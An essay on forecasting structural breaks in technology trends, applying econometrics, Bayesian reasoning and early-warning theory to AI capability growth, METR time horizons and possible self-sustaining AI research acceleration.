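After a small break, the analyst gets the best estimate by keeping all 12 years of data from before the break. If the growth rate doubled, including even one of those years makes the estimate worse.

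If an analyst must keep either all the old data or none, keeping them helps only when the change in growth rate, d, is smaller than K·√(1/v₁ + 1/v₂). This is the standard error of the difference between the average growth rates before and after the break, and here it is 0.32 doublings a year. Even if the analyst knows the break date, a test at the 5% level has 80% power only when the change is at least 2.8 standard errors, or 0.90 doublings a year. Breaks between 0.32 and 0.90 doublings a year therefore make the old data harmful but are too small for the test to detect reliably, so a non-significant result is not a good reason to fit one trend to the whole record.

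Pesaran and Timmermann also find that data from before a break are more useful when few points follow the break, or when the series was less noisy before the break than after it. In practice, the analyst knows neither the size nor the exact date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest averaging forecasts from several windows of different lengths, which avoids relying on one estimated date.

METR's doubling times for the time horizon also depend on how much past data is used. On its enlarged suite, the time horizon grows 3.6-fold a year on the trend since 2019, 6.9-fold on the trend since 2023 and 17-fold on the trend since 2024. When Kwa and colleagues looked about five years ahead in early 2025, they had six years of data, for which the error formula gives a variance of 5 + 25/6, or 9.2 units. With only the data since the start of 2024, roughly one year, it would have given 30.

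### AI forecasts that were too fast or too slow

Forecasts that extended short records of training compute would have been far too high or far too low. Amodei and Hernandez's doubling time of 3.4 months implies about 18,000-fold growth over four years. Sevilla and colleagues later found a doubling time of 5.6 months, which implies about 380-fold growth, so the first forecast would have been nearly 50 times too high. Lyzhov's doubling time of more than two years implies at most fourfold growth, which is too low by a factor of at least about 95.

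Estimates of how fast AI's cyber abilities are growing have been too low. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. It later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that trend too. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth in a year, and the second implies 5.9-fold growth. Even if growth had only matched the revised rate, a one-year forecast based on the first estimate would have been too low by about a factor of two.

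The boldest recent forecast of a slowdown came from *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026). The paper fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, the latest from November 2025. Such a curve rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then slows and approaches a ceiling. The best fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so on this curve the slowdown had already begun. Refitting the curve to the same 15 time horizons puts the ceiling at about 3.4 hours.

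Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, exceeded the simple S-curve's ceiling. Todd gives the model's 50% time horizon as 14 hours, but that figure comes from METR's enlarged suite, which had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%. METR's correction in March 2026 also cut recent values by up to 20%. Adjusting for both gives about 7 hours on the scale that Ge and colleagues used, or twice the ceiling. This conversion is rough, but METR later put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more on the enlarged suite.

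The curve had fitted the past better than any other in Ge and colleagues' paper, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors in minutes, so the scores depended almost entirely on the most capable models. The refitted curve gives GPT-4 a time horizon of less than half a minute, while METR had measured 5.4 minutes. This more than tenfold error barely affects the score because it amounts to only about five minutes. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon, where a tenfold error counts equally at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

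METR's original trend also underestimated progress, though by less. On the old scale, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2.3 hours in August 2025. A doubling time of seven months would have raised the record to just over 4 hours by February 2026, but Opus 4.6 reached 7 hours. The faster trend since 2024 was much more accurate. According to Todd, Opus 4.6 was slightly above it at a 50% success rate, and on it or slightly below at 80%. Similarly, when Epoch AI compared curves by their six-month forecasts, accelerating trends usually did best.

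Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic ability of language models and one for the gains from reasoning. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. By then the best models had reached the 16-hour limit of METR's suite, so the forecast is hard to check against this series.

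The model's reasoning doesn't depend on those dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points can keep rising steeply until the last curve levels off. On this account, each new technique takes over as the previous one stops improving, so a long record of steady growth would show only that new techniques had arrived in time so far. They think people who know the field should judge whether another will arrive. They offered the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and said they did not aim to make a rigorous forecast.

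A forecast can also be too high for the available test to check. Before METR had tested Mythos, Todd used the relationship between Anthropic's capability index and METR's results to predict a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours. He pointed out that the longest task in METR's suite takes 30 hours. METR later reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is consistent with his forecast but equally consistent with a true value of 17 hours, in which case his forecast was more than double the true value.

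## Breaks that have never happened before

A forecaster who has seen several breaks can estimate how often they ruin a forecast, but some possible breaks have no precedent. For example, if AI systems took over AI research, progress might accelerate in a way not seen in any earlier record. Forecasters could not determine beforehand whether it would by testing on past data.

### Two models that agree about the past

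Suppose a new invented technology has doubled once a year for six years, from 1 unit to 64. Under a steady model, it will keep doubling once a year forever. Under a threshold model, it will do so until performance reaches 1,024 and then double twice a year. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them:

odds after the data = odds before the data × P(data | threshold model) / P(data | steady model)

Both models assign every past reading the same probability, so the ratio on the right is exactly 1. An analyst who started by giving the threshold model a 10% probability still gives it 10% after six yearly readings, or after 2,000 daily ones. A year after the technology passes the threshold, the two models' predictions differ by one doubling. If readings are typically off by half a doubling, a single reading that matches the threshold model's prediction would raise that model's probability from 10%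 to about 45%.

The argument applies only if the models assign the same probability to the whole record, including the absence of a break so far. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be at any whole number of doublings from 1 to 20, and the technology has passed the first six without changing pace. That outcome has a probability of 0.7 under the threshold model and 1 under the steady model, so the probability of the threshold model falls from 10% to 7.2%. But the chance of a break at the next possible point rises slightly, from 0.50% to 0.52%, because the record has ruled out the first six points and the 7.2% is spread over the remaining 14.

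Information criteria can obscure this. The threshold model has two extra parameters, the threshold's location and the later growth rate, and neither improves the fit. The BIC penalty for them is 2 ln n, which corresponds to odds of n to 1 against the threshold model. The odds are 17 to 1 with 17 readings and 1,000 to 1 with 1,000, although none of the extra readings has any bearing on the threshold. The penalty is derived by assuming that more data will make the estimate of every parameter more precise, which is false for parameters that have not yet affected the data.

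### From Hume to the Mexican peso

Hume argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that every inference from experience assumes that the future will resemble the past. We can't justify this assumption by pointing out that it has worked so far, because that argument depends on the same assumption.

Goodman (1955), in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, showed that "resemble" is ambiguous. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain future date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald first examined after that date would be grue only if it were blue. Goodman argued that the definition of "grue" mentions a date only because we start with the words "green" and "blue". People who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen", would need a date to define "green",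 so mentioning a date doesn't make grue artificial. In his view, we extend "green" to new cases because people have long used it in predictions that succeeded.

Technology trends have the same ambiguity. Progress that is steady per year may not be steady per dollar of research, and the two descriptions give different forecasts if spending departs from its past trend. Preferring the simpler description is reasonable, but that preference is part of the prior.

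In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a practical reason to expect such failures. Statistical relationships in economics summarize decisions people made under the rules of their time, so changing the rules can change the relationships. *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks* (Castle, Fawcett and Hendry, 2011) describes how this happened in Britain after a new Banking Act in 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on sight deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. The demand for money shifted relative to prices, incomes and its other usual determinants, and earlier data on those determinants could not have revealed the shift. Lucas's remedy was to build models on features that would survive a change of rules, such as people's preferences, but until the rules change, an analyst has to assume which features those are.

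Economists call a related difficulty the peso problem. Mexico held the peso at 12.5 to the dollar from 1954, yet for years peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. The extra interest looked irrational until 1976, when the peso lost more than a third of its value. If investors saw an 8% chance each year of a 40% fall, they would have wanted about 3.2% a year in extra interest. There would have been a 43% chance of ten years passing without a devaluation, and an analyst who averaged returns over those years would have concluded that investors were earning an extra 3.2% a year for no risk.

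Prices can therefore contain information about events that are missing from the record. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* monitors real interest rates partly for this reason, since people who expect to become much richer have less incentive to save unless they earn a high return. But a price does not separate the chance of an event from its size, so an extra 3.2% would also fit a 16% chance of a 20% fall. Prices also reflect the opinions of investors who have seen the same uneventful record as everyone else.

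### What zero events establish

If breaks arrive independently at a constant rate, a record with no breaks limits how common they can be. The probability of no break in T years at a rate of λ per year is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is 3.0, so the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T.

| Years without a break | Highest compatible rate per year | Chance of a break in the next decade at that rate |
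|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 95% |
| 60 | 0.05 | 39% |
| 150 | 0.02 | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 1% |

Sixty years without a break are thus compatible with a rate of one break every 20 years, and also with a rate of zero. As with two or three past breaks, any forecast depends on the prior. The chance of a break in the next decade is 14% if all rates are considered equally likely beforehand, but 2% for a sceptic who adds one imaginary break in 500 years to the record.

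The upper limit holds only if conditions stay the same. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate how much coding agents help AI research, starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code. If only the time since then counts as evidence about a break caused by such agents, there were less than two years of evidence by the end of 2026. The upper limit is then more than one and a half breaks a year, which is too high to rule out almost anything.

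### How untested parameters fatten the tails

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows how uncertainty about a model's parameters makes extreme outcomes more likely. Suppose yearly changes in a technology follow a normal distribution. If the analyst knows its average and standard deviation, the chance that next year's change will be more than four standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 32,000. If the analyst has to estimate both from six past changes, the chance that it will be more than four estimated standard deviations above the estimated average is about 1 in 140, because the true standard deviation may be much larger than the estimate. With 31 past changes, the chance is roughly 1 in 4,000.

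Weitzman combined such fat tails with the assumption that welfare losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected loss from climate change could then be infinite with any finite amount of data.

Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that this result holds only if the tails are fat enough and losses grow fast enough, and that it implies society should pay almost anything to remove even a tiny chance of ruin. This is a strong objection to the infinite loss, but it doesn't affect the calculation with six past changes. With a short record, extreme outcomes in both directions are more likely than a fitted normal curve implies. How much more likely depends on the assumed distribution and prior, since the record contains no outcomes of that size.

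### Do long trends deserve trust?

People who extend long trends often point out that these trends have survived many changes of technology. Computing moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, and its cost kept falling. The calculation for quiet years also works for these changes. If a trend has survived five of them, the 95% upper limit on the chance that the next one will break it is 45%, and after ten it is still 26%.

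The trends that survived were also less steady than this defence suggests, since the rates at which computing costs fell and AI training compute grew both changed sharply. Progress continued through every change of technology, which is good evidence that it will continue in some form, but much weaker evidence that it will keep the same pace.

Another defence is that people keep predicting breaks that don't arrive when expected. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* questions forecasts that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made in 2005, including one that economic growth would make that year's debts look trivial by 2040. More than half of that period has passed with little sign of such growth. The slowdown that Ge and colleagues dated to mid-2025 did not appear on schedule either.

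Failed predictions of breaks are better evidence about the people who make them than about how often breaks occur. Suppose breaks happen in 5% of years, and commentators with no skill predict a break in 30% of years. Then 95% of their predictions will fail, even though breaks still happen in 5% of years. Breaks also happen without being predicted. Castle and colleagues note that neither the timing nor the size of the 2007–2010 financial crash was well anticipated.

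Those who distrust long trends argue that all past growth depended on human labour, and that this may soon change. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines could do all the work of production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically and the Kaldor facts would no longer hold. These are long-standing regularities that include a roughly stable division of income between labour and capital. Automating research alone might not have these effects.

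An unprecedented condition is a reason to expect a break only if some mechanism makes growth depend on it. Something unprecedented happens every year. The first chip with a billion transistors was unprecedented, and nobody expected it to break the growth trend. Informed people disagree about how much weight to give such mechanisms. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, participants estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records.

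### What it takes to forecast a break

Castle and colleagues list six requirements for forecasting a break. The break must have causes that precede it, relevant information must exist, and the forecaster must have that information in time. The forecaster also needs a model that uses the information and a workable way to select that model, and the forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful.

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 illustrates the requirements for forecasting an event that has no precedent in the data. The earthquake behind it had a physical cause, but nobody had the information needed to predict it. Once the wave had started, forecasters could have warned the coasts in its path if the Indian Ocean had had instruments like those already in the Pacific, but it had none. With such instruments, forecasters can now predict where and when a wave will land, even on a coast with no record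 of one, because physicists have tested the theory of how waves travel.

Economics has no comparably tested theory of breaks. Castle and colleagues know of no clear-cut economic example of a break forecast in advance. They separate the regular forces in an economic model from the drivers of breaks, such as new laws, wars and inventions, and suggest looking for data on these drivers in internet searches and prediction markets, among other sources. But they say a model needs at least one past shift to estimate the threshold at which the next will occur. Forecasters can sometimes use a shift from elsewhere, as British researchers did when they used estimates of how Americans had adapted to a financial innovation. This assumes that the two countries would respond alike.

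One of their simulations shows why the past shift is necessary. In records of 100 observations, a variable z has no effect on the series y until observation 95, when it begins to raise y by about four times the standard deviation of y's random shocks. No model fitted to earlier data could have estimated the size of this effect, because until then it was zero. Even after the break, a single model fitted to the whole record estimated the effect of z as close to zero, although its true value was now 1. The researchers recovered the true value only by using the few observations after the break.

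Having past breaks to learn from does not guarantee good forecasts either. In another simulation, breaks recurred and the forecasting model had the correct form. The model did considerably better than simple rules at the moment of a moderate break, but the simple rules often did better when breaks were small, or large but rare.

A forecaster who fails to predict a break can still try to detect it quickly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, look for forecast errors that keep growing in the same direction. With only two or three errors, though, this method may produce frequent false alarms, as McCracken found with a similar test.

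### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues provide a mechanism for an unprecedented break in AI progress. They ask when progress would keep accelerating even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a model of given ability needs half as much computing power to train. Better algorithms have two effects on the speed of further discoveries. First, they use up the easier ideas or open the way to new ones. Second, they make AI models more capable, which helps with research. Acceleration sustains itself if a 1% rise in efficiency raises the speed of discovery by more than 1% in total, because the growth rate of efficiency then rises as efficiency does. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first effect alone is well below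 1%.

With assumptions that let them use historical data, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the condition to

r × s × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the return to research, which they measure by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The research gain from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is s, and 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when A rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1 and s must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

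Cunningham and colleagues estimate s, the productivity gain per point of model score, by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that gain puts s at (ln 4)/16, or about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining, but that s seems to be rising.

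Their conclusion depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use. The other published estimates in their own paper give quite different thresholds if research effort still triples each year:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research (r) | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
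| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a 9% gain would be enough. But the fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Assuming that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding, Kwa infers from the company's code output that coding agents made them about 2.8 times as productive. Research also needs computing power, so by a rule of thumb that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, this gain would speed up research as a whole by a factor of only about 1.8. That speedup is less than 4% per ECI point, which is below every threshold in the table.

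Better data could narrow these ranges. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies track how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital, because capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI has automated. Cunningham and colleagues would like randomized trials to measure how much a more capable model adds to research.

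Even perfect measurements of the past would leave some assumptions untested. In the conventional model, capability equals A × T, where T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme alternative in which new algorithms work only at large scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The two formulas give identical results unless automated research pushes A above T. If that happens, capability keeps rising with A under the conventional formula, but under the alternative it stops rising until someone adds more computing power. The formulas differ in the same way as the steady and threshold models, except that the unprecedented event here is a stall. Historical evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster at large scale makes some dependence on computing power more plausible, but it can't show exactly where a stall would begin.

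A real acceleration can also stop. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that step ten times as efficient, overall efficiency rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if that step becomes infinitely efficient, overall efficiency only doubles. Analysts who measured the feedback early in such an acceleration could find that it met the condition for sustaining itself.

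The measured return to research may also change once AI does much of the work, as Lucas's critique suggests. The formula for r assumes steady growth, which an acceleration would end. Past research inputs were also mostly human teams and their computers, and a million copies of one AI researcher working at once might find it harder to add to one another's work. That would weaken the conventional reasoning, described in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that a loop of fully automated research will explode if algorithm quality has grown faster than research inputs.

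Models of this kind give very different dates for explosive growth, even when the feedback is strong enough to produce it. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulate an economy that automates all software research and 5% of research elsewhere, and it reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, the same researchers note that explosive growth may take many decades to appear if the feedback is only just above the threshold.

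Suppose a 1% rise in A increases the speed of discovery by (1 + δ)%, where δ is the margin above the threshold, and A is currently tripling each year. The growth rate then takes 0.5/(1.1δ) years to double, which is about eleven months if δ is 0.5 and nine years if δ is 0.05. If δ is small, an economy could therefore be past the threshold for years before a break test had much chance of detecting it.

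### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If analysts cannot test for a break that has not happened, they can look for changes that theory says should precede it. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six diagnostics for a future in which information technology makes economic growth rise without apparent limit:

- Capital can readily replace labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
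- Capital receives a rising share of income.
- The stock of capital is rising relative to output, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
- Computers, software and other information capital make up a rising share of all capital.
- Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. To roughly estimate the timing, he extended the recent observed rise in capital's share of income, about half a percentage point a year, and found that the share would reach 80% around 2100. In his simulated economy, growth had become explosive by the time the share reached that level. The straight-line extension is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because capital's share should rise faster as a singularity approaches.

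The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since kept three of Nordhaus's six diagnostics and added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. It dropped two because they are hard to measure, and a third, capital relative to output, because the expected direction is unclear. The ratio might rise at first if machines accumulate before they raise output much, but it could eventually fall if each machine produces far more. Two groups that broadly agree about the mechanism can therefore disagree about whether a given change is a warning.

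For each indicator, the lab fits a model to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates how far the indicator could move by chance. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of a transformation, and one at or above the 95th as strong evidence. On 1 July 2026, six indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

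If nothing had changed and the 12 indicators were independent, six or more would reach the 80th percentile only about 2% of the time. But several of them overlap, including two that track the growing importance of software. The lab also compares current readings with each indicator's level in 2010, so the continuation of an old trend can count as evidence. The two strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to the share of software and R&D in business assets. Both were continuing long upward trends, which may be steps towards a transformation but are not signs of a break. Growth in output and productivity, which should eventually change most, was rated neutral.

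The lab can use quiet years to estimate how often its thresholds will give false alarms, although 23 years is a short record for this. The record contains no singularity, so the lab can't use it to estimate how often the thresholds would detect a real one. It has to rely on theory to predict which indicators would move, in which direction and how early.

Claims of a break in productivity can also be made before there is enough data to support them. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a claim that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025. An Economist article, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimated growth that year at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average of 2%. Growth can double from a weak year and still be at an ordinary level, and by July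 2026 the lab's productivity indicators showed no break.

### Early-warning signals and their false alarms

Ecologists and climate scientists look for warnings in the random fluctuations of a system. As *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2009) explains, some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If a fraction φ of each deviation remains in the next period, the variance of the fluctuations is proportional to

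1 / (1 − φ²)

When φ, the correlation between neighbouring readings, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance becomes about four times as large. An analyst can therefore watch for increases in both, even without having seen the system tip before.

The signals are hard to measure in short records. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 between two stretches of 25 observations, the expected difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.22. Frontier series in AI have even fewer points, and their scatter can also change when different companies set the records or evaluators switch benchmarks.

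Some abrupt changes give no such warning because a random shock pushes the system into a different state while its recovery rate stays the same. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking*, analysed Greenland ice records of the sudden warmings during the last ice age and found no sign that the climate had been losing stability beforehand. They concluded that random fluctuations probably caused the jumps, which would make them very hard to predict.

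Studying only systems that tipped can make warning signals look more reliable than they are. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected the runs that happened to tip by chance. The warning signals often appeared in those runs too, because a system on its way to a chance transition drifts steadily in one direction, which looks like slow recovery.

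The method also assumes that the system has a resting state that it returns to. A lake or a fishery may have one, and researchers can test the signals by disturbing similar lakes until they tip. A technology that improves every year has no resting state, so an analyst would have to treat its trend line as one. Scatter around that line can grow because developers release models less regularly, or because a benchmark is running out of hard questions, even if the pace of progress is not about to change.
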